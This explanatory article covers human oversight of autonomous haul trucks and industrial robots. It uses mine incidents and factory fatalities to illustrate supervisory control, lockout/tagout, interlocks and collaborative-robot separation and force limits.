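# Human oversight of autonomous machines in factories and transport, and the safety of workers

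## What it means for a person to oversee an autonomous machine

Human oversight of a machine means watching one that acts by itself, judging whether what it does is safe, and correcting or stopping it when it is not. Psychologists and control engineers were already studying this in process plants and aircraft cockpits in the 1970s. Since then, machines that work without step-by-step commands have spread to mines, warehouses and public roads. People still work with or around nearly all of them. They watch screens, clear faults, give advice from a distance or simply work in the same space. However, we can infer little from a person's presence about whether that person can prevent harm or who protects them.

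An incident at a mine in Western Australia, described in *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* from the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, shows the difficulty. A trailer that supplied wireless coverage to a fleet of driverless haul trucks failed, and two of the trucks stopped. The site sent two operators to board them and recover them by hand. Staff wrongly believed that none of the driverless trucks could resume by itself, and instructions went out to deactivate the vehicles in the area. The two trucks had never lost their connection. They had stopped because the system projected a "safety bubble" around nearby vehicles that had lost theirs. While the operators were moving to board, someone deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles. The bubble disappeared, and the two trucks reverted to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator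 got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

Two machines had stopped, and a person had to decide whether they could continue. Someone in effect made that decision by switching off a different vehicle, apparently without realizing they were making it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use three phrases for a person's place in a machine's decisions. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's decision before it takes an action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. The phrases apply to particular actions, not whole machines, because a truck may brake by itself but still need a person's permission to enter a loading area.

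*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where people's responses help to train a model. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) gives one of the clearest statements of the threefold division. It sorts robotic weapons by whether they fire only on a human command, fire under an operator who can override them, or fire without any human input. It also counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to make a difference, a qualification that matters well beyond weapons. One of its examples is a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, whose operator had, by one expert's account, half a second to exercise a veto.

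*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) reserves on-the-loop supervision, the weaker arrangement, for low-risk systems, with examples from health care, finance and education. Industry does not follow this rule. A haul truck can kill, but it runs with a human on the loop, presumably because a fleet would hardly be worth automating if a person had to approve every move.

The mine's operators acted as though they were in the loop. They assumed the stopped trucks would move only on a person's command, but the trucks could restart once a condition cleared. The two states look much the same from a few metres away.

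### Supervisory control and the levels of driving automation

The arrangement at such a mine is usually called supervisory control, a term that owes much to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. A person sets goals and monitors the process, while a computer runs it from moment to moment. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision between a driverless truck and a manned water cart that shows both this division of labour and a weakness in it. A control room operator directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator, and the truck did the driving. But the intersection existed only in the control system, with no sign or marking on the ground, and the driver of the oncoming water cart did not know the truck's assigned path. Supervisory control puts the plan into software, where the supervisor can inspect it but people on the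 ground may not be able to.

The engineering society SAE International grades the automation of road vehicles from 0 to 5, according to who drives and who must step in. A person drives at Levels 0 to 2. Level 0 offers at most warnings and momentary help, Level 1 assists with steering or speed, and Level 2 assists with both while the driver watches the road throughout. From Level 3 the system drives. Level 3 and 4 systems drive only within their operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions they were designed for. A Level 3 system still relies on a person to take over on request. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, without that person. A Level 5 system must too, but it is not limited to particular conditions. The level describes the intended division of work between person and system and does not measure how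 well the vehicle drives.

### Four positions a worker can hold

"The human" in these phrases covers people in quite different situations. It helps to separate four of them.

An on-site supervisor watches the machine from a control room or from a seat inside it, and can stop or redirect it. The difficulty is mostly in staying attentive and having enough time to act. A remote adviser sees the machine through cameras and data links and sends it information or advice while it keeps driving itself. The adviser may be able to influence what happens next but not prevent it, and knows only what the link transmits.

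Maintainers work within the machine's reach when they clear jams, replace parts and recover stalled vehicles, so above all they need to be certain that the machine cannot move. The standard method is lockout/tagout, in which the worker cuts the energy supply and physically locks it off before starting. WorkSafe WA similarly distinguishes a truck that staff have suspended from one in "exception mode", which is unsafe to approach because it may resume. The two trucks at the mine were in exception mode.

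Finally, some people only work near the machine, such as the driver of the water cart. They have no control over it, often have no information about what it will do next, and may well bear the greatest physical risk.

People move between these positions. The two operators walked up as maintainers and became bystanders when the horns sounded, and one of them was a driver by the end of the episode. A rule that ties protection to job title will not account for such changes.

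The distinction affects which protections can work. Safety engineers rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. Removing the hazard comes first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, then engineering measures such as guards and interlocks, then procedures, training and warnings, and finally protective equipment. A supervisor's vigilance ranks well below the first three, which do not depend on anyone's attention. An engineered safety function such as a protective stop works whether or not a supervisor is looking at the screen.

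At the mine, the upper part of the hierarchy worked at first. The trucks stopped by protocol and the bubble held them. But the safeguards on the bubble itself failed. Among the contributory causes, WorkSafe WA lists the ability of personnel to override functions designed as critical safety controls, and it notes that the trucks did not detect a person about to board. Once the bubble was gone, the operators had only status lights, which they did not observe, and a horn. These are warnings, which protect people only if they notice them and still have room to move.

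Even a good safety function does not make oversight unnecessary, because engineers can build safety functions only for the situations they foresee, and somebody must deal with the rest. The best-known argument in the field is about whether people can do this well.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators in process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to automate the operator away. But designers make errors too, and they cannot automate everything. They leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody chose to suit a person.

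The operator's two main remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong. Bainbridge notes that taking over requires physical skills, which deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can change a process from one level to another smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process oscillate around its target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet operators take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they should be more skilled and less burdened than average, but are likely to be neither.

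Knowledge decays in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called by an alarm to act at once has had no time to do so.

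Bainbridge thought monitoring was in one respect impossible. Citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring must therefore be left to an automatic alarm, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the computer is used precisely where it can decide faster and on more dimensions than they can. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

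Her last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators could take manual control for a short period each shift or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until operators can no longer control it. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. Where failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process.

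Bainbridge's five-page paper draws on scattered studies and plant experience, and does not measure how often operators fail. The evidence since then is mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites critics who doubt that people can supervise automated systems reliably, but also cases in which operators caught the machine's errors. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony to software agents, where users tire of approving repeated requests, but describe the evidence as emerging.

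The mine fits Bainbridge's account only in part. She supposed that frequent alarms would at least give operators plenty of practice. WorkSafe WA suggests that earlier communication faults may instead have desensitised the operators to the hazard. People seem to learn something useful from frequent interruptions only if these resemble the dangerous case. After a run of harmless stoppages, operators may come to assume that a stopped truck is safe.

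### Four conditions for effective oversight

Bainbridge explains how oversight decays. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, ask what makes oversight effective. They assume that its main purpose is to reduce risk, and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The first condition is causal power, which means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A button that halts a whole production line is still a real option, even if it is an unattractive one. The second condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what the risk is, and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary. The third is self-control,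 the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job of watching autonomous vehicles that is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the person must want to reduce the risk, with due regard to other people's interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. They concede that this makes the definition vague, but consider the vagueness a merit because a person overseeing a factory robot needs different powers from one overseeing a university admissions tool.

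Whoever deactivated the last vehicle at the mine had a great deal of causal power, because doing so set two trucks in motion. The operators on the ground had very little, since they could move away but only the one who reached the cab could control anything.

Epistemic access failed more widely. The instructions were based on a false belief about why the trucks had stopped, and the operators did not identify which mode the trucks were in. The indicator lights showed some of the relevant information. But WorkSafe WA also found a lack of understanding of how the trucks behave in their various modes, which would have made the lights less useful.

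Both operators seem to have had self-control. They reacted to the horn in time, and Sterz and colleagues count even a split-second reflex as a decision if the person follows it through. The one doubt is the possible desensitisation, which resembles what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues are unsure whether to class this as a lapse of self-control or of intention. Nothing in the regulator's account suggests that anyone intended anything other than a safe recovery.

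This result is awkward for a theory centred on the individual overseer. Somebody had power without the knowledge to use it safely, while the people in danger had little of either. Perhaps no single person met all of the first three conditions for the restart, in which case, by this definition, nobody on the spot was morally responsible for preventing it. Those who designed the system or organised the recovery could still be responsible, and Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, but each must satisfy the conditions separately unless one adapts the definition to groups.

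The conditions are also less independent in practice than in theory. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice in overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These self-reports do not show that the participants performed worse, but they give some reason to expect that an overseer with only nominal power will also stop feeling answerable for the outcome.

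### From the overseer to the organisation

A more recent framework, set out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), addresses the organisational side of oversight. It came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The framework defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

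"Deliberate" excludes a worker who happens to be standing nearby. An organisation must assign the role, train the person and give the role a place in its structure. The definition also assumes that oversight is often shared by several people, and sometimes by several organisations.

Gaube and colleagues divide the factors that make oversight succeed or fail into three kinds. Human factors are the overseers' knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour. Technical factors include system reliability, failure detection and interface design. Organisational factors are the available time and resources and the clarity of each person's responsibilities. The causes at the mine were of all three kinds: uncertainty about the trucks' modes, a communications network with limited redundancy, and a recovery in which people approached the trucks while others removed what was holding them. Retraining the two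 operators would have addressed only some of these causes.

The framework is more specific than the four conditions about how an overseer's knowledge can fail. To monitor a machine, the overseer must have the relevant cue available, detect it and interpret it correctly. At the mine, nobody noticed the mode lights, although they were available, and everyone could see that the trucks had stopped but misread the reason. To intervene, the overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a suitable action must be feasible.

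Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight by time scale. Real-time oversight means halting or correcting a single action. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns over many actions, which leads to redesign or retraining, and compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties. The earlier communication faults at the mine were a matter for systemic oversight. Someone who had studied them might have changed the recovery procedure, or added a sensor to detect people boarding, before anyone had to jump when the horn sounded.

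A count of injuries would miss a case like this one, in which the two operators were unhurt because they were warned and moved quickly, so the outcome test has to include near misses as evidence. The framework itself has not yet been tested against outcomes. Its developers applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that it helped to clarify roles and dependencies. They did not measure whether harm declined, and none of the four cases was a factory or a vehicle fleet. In the hiring case, two people formally held the overseer's role, and the written description of their duties revealed a risk, which a mine manager might recognise, that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

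## Workers killed inside robot cells

Most industrial robots work inside a cell, a fenced area that people should enter only when the robot cannot move. During ordinary production, the fence provides nearly all the protection, and nobody has to watch the robot for safety. But a worker sometimes has to go in to clear a jammed part or clean a sensor. Like the two operators at the Australian mine, the worker is then beside a machine that may be stopped only until it receives a signal.

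Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, dates the first robot-related death in the United States to 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant. The robot kept running, and nobody found the body for another half an hour. In 1984 the arm of a die-casting robot struck and killed another worker, who had entered its cell without shutting off the power. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, described the 1984 death as the first publicly documented case, so the 1979 death cannot have been widely known.

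### What should protect the person inside

The outermost protection is an interlocked guard. A switch on the gate stops the robot when somebody opens the gate, and the robot cannot run automatically again until the gate is shut. Somebody must also press a reset button to restart it, because the gate can close behind a person who is still inside.

An interlock acts through the control system and usually leaves the machine connected to its energy supply. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal regulator, therefore does not accept push buttons or selector switches as a way of isolating a machine for repair. Repairs call for lockout/tagout, which goes roughly as follows:

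1. The worker identifies every source of energy that could move the machine, including compressed air and the weight of a raised arm, and warns the people affected.
2. The worker stops the machine with its normal controls.
3. The worker opens the disconnect switch and closes the valves, which physically separates the machine from its supply.
4. Everyone who will go in puts a personal lock on the switch, with a tag that names its owner, and keeps the key. A clasp with several holes lets a whole crew lock the same switch.
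5. The worker releases or blocks any energy left in the machine, for instance by bleeding the air lines or propping up the arm.
6. The worker tries the start button to confirm that nothing moves, and returns it to off.

To restart the machine, the crew clears away its tools and checks that nobody is inside. Nobody restores the power until each person has removed their own lock. A tag without a lock is only a warning. Lockout counts as a procedure in the hierarchy of controls because somebody has to choose to do it, but once the lock is on, it holds even if nobody is paying attention.

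Technicians need the power on for some work, such as teaching a robot a new path or finding the cause of an erratic movement, because they have to see the robot move. Robots have a manual mode for this, in which ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, normally limits their speed to 250 millimetres a second. The technician carries a handheld control with a three-position enabling switch, and the robot moves only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. Nobody outside the cell should be able to start the robot while it is in this mode.

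The control that returns the robot to automatic running belongs outside the fence, at a place from which a person can see the whole cell. Where machinery or stacked goods block the view, designers can add sensors that detect a person, or a second reset button inside the cell that somebody must press on the way out. (Robots that work without a fence rely on limits of distance and force instead.)

### Ronald Adams at Dundee

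Ronald Adams Sr., a 63-year-old machine repairman, had worked for 19 years at the carmaker Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. He died on 7 April 2025 after an accident during the repair of an industrial washer. White (2026), in *One year since the death of Stellantis worker Ronald Adams Sr*, writes that an overhead gantry suddenly activated and crushed his upper torso. The World Socialist Web Site, which published the article, is campaigning over the death and blames the company and the union, so its account needs some caution, but the outline agrees with other reports. The county sheriff's office said the call for help came at around 1:25 a.m., according to The Blade's *Employee killed in workplace accident at Dundee Engine Plant* (2025).

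Most of the detail comes from a lawsuit by Adams's widow, Shamenia Stewart-Adams. The Detroit News obtained the court documents. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian summary of the Detroit News reporting, describes a plant that crews were refitting to build a new four-cylinder engine. Adams was working on a large machine that washes engine parts. A robotic arm, presumably part of the gantry in White's account, carried parts to and from the washer. Two colleagues went on a break and left him alone at the equipment. When one of them came back a few minutes later, Adams was slumped over with his right hand on the conveyor, and the arm was pinning his right shoulder. His colleagues called a plant electrician to raise the arm.

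The lawsuit mainly concerns a safeguard on the washer. The family alleges that somebody had bypassed it electronically with a special key, which allowed Adams to approach and work on the washer while the surrounding equipment, including the arm, was not in a safe mode. They also allege that the plant lacked adequate guards and safe working procedures. As far as the public record shows, no court has ruled on these allegations. ClubAlfa's *Corporate safety mantras fail*, an English-language article that refers to a "cheater key", says that court filings "reveal" the bypass, but a filing by one party establishes only what that party claims. It is also unclear who used the key. The family's lawyer told the Detroit News that there was no evidence that Adams had.

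Fives Cinetic, which the suit names as the washer's supplier, denies fault and says the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had applied safe working procedures. The judge refused Stellantis's request to dismiss the suit, so the case can continue, but did not decide what caused the accident.

The court documents also describe an apparent warning two days before the death, when a worker reported that the robotic system had moved while in a test mode. If both this report and the family's allegation are accurate, the robot sometimes moved when it should not have, and a safeguard meant to keep people away from it when it moved was disabled. However, nothing public shows that the same fault caused the fatal movement, or what managers did with the report.

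According to the family, the death was possible because a key overrode the interlock. Technicians sometimes have a legitimate reason to override a guard, such as needing to watch a machine run, but a proper manual mode makes up for the lost protection by limiting the machine to low speed and requiring an enabling switch. The key the family describes seems to have removed the protection without replacing it.

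Lockout should have been the next barrier, but Adams was repairing the washer when the robot arm killed him. Locking out the washer's supply would not have stopped the arm, which had its own drives, unless the plant's procedure covered both machines. A similar problem had occurred at the mine, where the safety of two trucks depended on the state of a third vehicle. A lockout procedure has to start from where the worker will stand and cover everything that can reach that spot. There is no public information on whether anyone locked out anything at Dundee.

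The state regulator, the Michigan Occupational Safety and Health Administration (MIOSHA), could settle some of these questions, but more than fifteen months after the death it had released no findings, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026). A spokesperson said only that the case remained open. For now, the public knows about the causes mainly from claims made by parties to a lawsuit.

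### The restart at Goseong

In the second case, a robot crushed a man in his forties at a food plant in Goseong, South Korea, on 21 September 2026. He died four days later. The man worked for a contractor, and the plant belongs to Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. The immediate cause is clearer than in the first case, although press reports disagree about the details.

According to the police account in the Seoul Shinmun (서울신문) report *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026), the robot had stopped, and the man and a colleague in his fifties went underneath to inspect it. The police believe that the colleague came out first, thought the other man had too, and started the machine. Ottogi gave much the same account in a regulatory disclosure, according to NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), and added that the colleague had pressed the reset button.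 The police say the arm pressed the man against the floor, while Ottogi says it pressed him against a pallet.

이 (2026), in a second Seoul Shinmun article, *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사*, gives a rather different explanation, also attributed to the company. In this account, a problem arose while staff were testing the equipment. Workers stopped the machine and dealt with the problem, and staff cleared the area before the restart, but nobody noticed that one man was still inside, tidying products on the pallet. 최 (2026), in *'오뚜기SF 공장' 40대 작업자 압착 사고로 숨져*, reports for the regional broadcaster KNN that he was stacking noodles when a sorting machine caught him. The accounts also differ on whether the accident happened at 11:45 or 11:59 in the morning, and on when the labour ministry ordered work to stop. 서울신문 puts the order on the day of the accident, while 이 puts it on the day the man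 died.

The fourteen-minute difference hardly matters, but the disagreement about the restart is important. In the police version, one man was mistaken about where another was. In the version with a test and a clearance, someone took on the job of emptying the cell but did not check that it was empty, which draws attention to whoever organised the test. Both versions can be true if the man who pressed the button was also the one who thought everybody had left. The police account and the disclosure match in some detail about him, so their version is probably better supported for now, though the police present it as a provisional reconstruction.

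In either version, a person outside could start the robot and the person inside could not prevent it. Since a reset button was enough to start it, there was almost certainly no lock on the robot's power supply. If the dead man's own lock had been on the switch, the robot would not have moved even if his colleague had made the same mistake. An interlocked gate might not have helped, because it allows a restart once somebody has closed it. The only remaining safeguard was the chance that his colleague would see him from the button. A man underneath a robot or behind a loaded pallet may well be invisible from outside, but none of these reports describes the layout.

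Two months earlier, a contractor's employee aged 28 was killed in a metalworking machine at an HL Mando car-parts plant in Pyeongtaek. According to *안전장치 해제된 사이···청년 하청노동자 또 숨졌다*, a report in the daily Kyunghyang Shinmun (경향신문), he went into the machine alone the day before it was due for repair, and somebody outside who did not know he was there switched it on. The machine had an interlock to stop it when a person was inside, but someone had disabled it. The metalworkers' union blames the company for demanding that the repairs finish a week early.

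Korean rules require an employer to stop a machine during maintenance or inspection and either lock the start control or put a sign on it. 경향신문 reports that there was neither a lock nor a sign at Pyeongtaek. Allowing a sign instead of a lock weakens the rule, because a sign cannot stop anybody from starting the machine.

### Counting the deaths

As in most known American cases, the victims in Dundee and Goseong were dealing with a machine that needed attention. The evidence on the American cases comes mainly from Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research body for workplace safety. Because official injury statistics had no separate code for robots, Layne searched the written descriptions in the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each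 match to confirm that a robot was involved.

He found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. Of these, 34 involved stationary robots, and in 32 of the descriptions, the robot hit or caught the worker while moving under its own power. Michigan and Ohio, where much of the car industry is, had six deaths each.

Maintenance appears in 24 of the 41 descriptions, or 58.5 per cent. Of those 24, 17 specify the type of maintenance, and in 12 of the 17 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs are often short, and a full lockout can take longer than the work itself, which may be one reason people skip it. Layne treats the share as a lower bound, because many descriptions are too brief to mention what the worker was doing. The share rises from 42 per cent in the first half of the period to 73 per cent in the second, but the later descriptions are fuller, so the rise does not show that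 maintenance became more dangerous.

The total is probably also too low, because the search would have missed descriptions that used another word for the machine, such as "manipulator". EHS Today and Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* both report that NIOSH researchers had earlier counted 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. Layne confirmed every case, which may explain part of the difference. But if the total can vary by a third depending on the method, small changes from year to year mean very little.

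These figures are also not enough to calculate a risk. Deaths stayed roughly level while yearly installations of robots worldwide grew about eightfold, from 50,000 to 400,000. Each robot may have become safer, or people may have entered cells less often. A maintenance worker would want to know the risk per entry, but nobody counted the entries.

There seems to be no later national count of deaths, and NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024) still cites Layne. A more recent study, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, uses the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA, which are mostly about people who survived. It recommends guards and sensors that can detect a single limb, and measures to prevent finger amputations. A sensor that is good at detecting fingers would not necessarily have detected a man behind a pallet, so the findings on injuries are a poor guide to preventing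 deaths.

### What US law requires

OSHA has no standard written specifically for robots, so it applies general ones. The lockout standard covers the servicing of any machine whose unexpected start-up could injure someone, and other rules require guards on dangerous machinery. The "general duty" clause in federal law also requires employers to remove recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Some states, including Michigan, enforce their own rules, which must be at least as effective as the federal ones.

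The death of a postal worker in November 2025 shows what the lockout standard requires in practice. The worker died in a conveyor at a distribution centre in Allen Park, Michigan. CBS News' *USPS fined amid investigation into worker's death at Michigan distribution center* (2026) reports that OSHA found the postal service had not inspected its procedures at least once a year, had not trained everyone authorised to make repairs, and had let a maintenance crew work without a group lockout device. It had also failed to ensure that protection continued when shifts or staff changed. OSHA first proposed a fine of $66,250 and has since reduced it to $26,481, a weak deterrent for an employer of that size.

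Employers depend largely on guidance and voluntary industry standards for work on robots with the power on. Layne cites the chapter on industrial robots in OSHA's technical manual for the point that many injuries happen during repair, testing and programming, but the manual does not create duties. ISO 10218 and its American counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06, set the requirements for enabling switches, manual speed and the position of the reset button. OSHA can refer to such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard, but this enforces them less directly than a rule would. EHS Today reports that John Howard, then director of NIOSH, said in 2017 that little government guidance existed on integrating robots safely into workplaces. He was speaking mainly of robots that work alongside people.

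A robot standard probably would not have made a difference for a restart like the one at Goseong, because the general lockout rule in the United States would already forbid it. The rule exempts minor servicing that is routine and integral to production, but only if the employer provides other effective protection. The case for a robot standard is somewhat stronger for Dundee. A specific rule could say who may hold a bypass key, what speed limit applies while the key is in use, and who must take a robot out of service after someone reports that it has moved unexpectedly. At present, an inspector has to derive most of these requirements from general duties.

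### Who controls the restart

At Goseong, a human was fully in the loop, since the robot moved only when a person restarted it. In the terms that Sterz and colleagues use, the man at the button had causal power but lacked epistemic access, because he did not know that the cell was occupied. The man inside knew this but had no causal power.

This is harder to say of Dundee, because no public information establishes whether anyone commanded the arm to move. If it moved by itself, nobody was controlling it at that moment, and the decisions that mattered came earlier, when someone overrode the safeguard (if the family is right) and when someone kept the system in service after the fault report. In either case, Adams appears to have had no control over whether the arm could start.

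Training people to look before they press the button would help a little, but at Goseong the colleague evidently believed he already knew where the other man was. People are often wrong about where someone else is, but they almost always know when they are inside a machine themselves. A personal lock lets the person inside prevent a restart, even if everyone else has forgotten about him. An enabling switch does the same for work with the power on, provided that each person in the cell carries one.

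Both depend on the worker having the equipment and enough time to use it, which is largely up to the employer. They also depend on the worker using it every time, and somebody who clears the same jam several times a shift may stop doing so. Some cells therefore build the lock into the gate. The gate opens only with a key, and removing that key from its place stops the robot. The worker carries the key inside, and the robot cannot restart until the key is returned. This makes the safe way into the cell also the quickest, unless someone has a spare key.

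## Robots that work beside people without a fence

A fence or a lock protects a worker by keeping the person and the moving robot apart, so it doesn't help when both have to work on the same engine block at the same time. In such workplaces, engineers build limits into the robot's control system instead. The robot slows down or stops when a person comes near, or it moves too gently to injure anyone, so nobody has to watch it. Manufacturers sell these robots as collaborative robots, or cobots.

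The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016 as a supplement to ISO 10218, set out how to design such limits. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, from the North American automation trade association A3, lists its four techniques. In a monitored stop, the robot stands still with its power on while a person is in the shared space. In hand guiding, a person leads the arm directly. The other two techniques let the robot move by itself near people. Speed and separation monitoring keeps it far enough away to stop before it touches anyone, while power and force limiting allows contact but restricts its force.

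ISO published a revised ISO 10218 in February 2025. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that combine a robot with tools, sensors and safeguards. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), the revision includes the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. The 2011 edition only implied that integrators are responsible for the safety of the workpieces, the intended use and the safeguarding. The new edition states this explicitly, as the robot maker Teradyne explains in Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. A robot arm that meets Part 1 can therefore still be part of a dangerous application.

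### Keeping a distance

The central quantity in speed and separation monitoring is the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the specification's definition, which is the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared space. If speeds stay constant until the robot brakes, the distance is

Sₚ = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

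- vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) is the person's approach. The person moves towards the robot at speed vₕ during the system's reaction time Tᵣ and the robot's braking time Tₛ.
- vᵣTᵣ is the distance the robot travels at speed vᵣ before it starts to brake.
- Sₛ is the distance it travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, or how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
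- Z is an allowance for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If no sensor measures the person's speed, designers assume 1.6 metres a second, or 2.0 when the person is less than half a metre away (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*). The first figure is a brisk walking pace, so the formula does not fully cover someone who runs. For a light curtain, the allowance C is 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the curtain's detection capability in millimetres. A 30-millimetre curtain therefore needs an allowance of 128 millimetres.

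Suppose a robot moves towards a person at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at a constant 5 metres per second squared. It needs 0.2 seconds and 0.1 metres to stop. At 2 metres a second, it needs 0.4 seconds and 0.4 metres. With 0.2 metres for C and Z together, the distances are:

| Contribution | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m |
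| Robot's travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 m |
| Braking distance | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Intrusion and measurement error | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 0.88 m | 1.60 m |

The braking distance quadruples because it grows with the square of the speed, and the person also has more time to approach. The total does not quite double, since the allowances stay the same. Doubling the speed again, to 4 metres a second, would raise the total to 3.64 metres. A fast robot therefore needs a lot of empty floor around it, although the factory hoped to save floor space by removing the fence.

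Some published examples understate the distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 metres, before any sensor allowances, for a UR10e arm that moves at 5 metres a second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within 100 milliseconds and 50 millimetres. But under constant braking, an arm that takes 100 milliseconds to stop from that speed travels 250 millimetres, which raises the total to about 0.44 metres. The 4 milliseconds also cover only two cycles of the robot's control loop, not the time the sensor needs to detect the person, which is usually far longer.

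Many installations simplify matters with zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a scheme in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is in a green zone, slows down when the person enters a yellow one and stops when the person reaches a red one. The formula is a guideline for sizing the zones. A laser scanner can detect when something enters a zone, but it cannot distinguish a person from a trolley, so the robot sometimes slows down unnecessarily.

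Bricher and Müller used a depth camera and neural networks to locate the worker, or individual parts of the worker's body. A KUKA arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other tasks there. When the worker came too close, the arm slowed to a speed at which contact should be harmless, instead of stopping. The best of the four methods they tested shortened the work cycle by more than 15 per cent compared with a laser scanner, and by up to 35 per cent compared with an arm that always moved slowly.

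However, the delay in sensing could add up to 1.4 metres to the required distance, which corresponds to a reaction time of almost 0.9 seconds at walking speed. Beyond about 5 metres from the camera, errors in depth could exceed half a metre, and one of the methods did not detect people in certain poses. The failure to detect people is the most serious problem, because Z can only allow for errors in the position of someone the system has detected. The experiment had one subject and one task, and Bricher and Müller say that their system is not certified or ready for use.

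### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting is based on the assumption that the robot will sometimes touch someone. ISO/TS 15066 sets maximum forces and pressures for each region of the body. The limits are lower for clamping, where the body part cannot recoil, than for a brief impact, where it can. The pressure limits came mainly from experiments at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against volunteers until they reported pain. Pain usually begins well before injury, so the limits leave some margin. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012), written while the specification was in preparation, reports tests of a device that measures the forces of a robot's impact on a person, and uses the device to evaluate the proposed limits.

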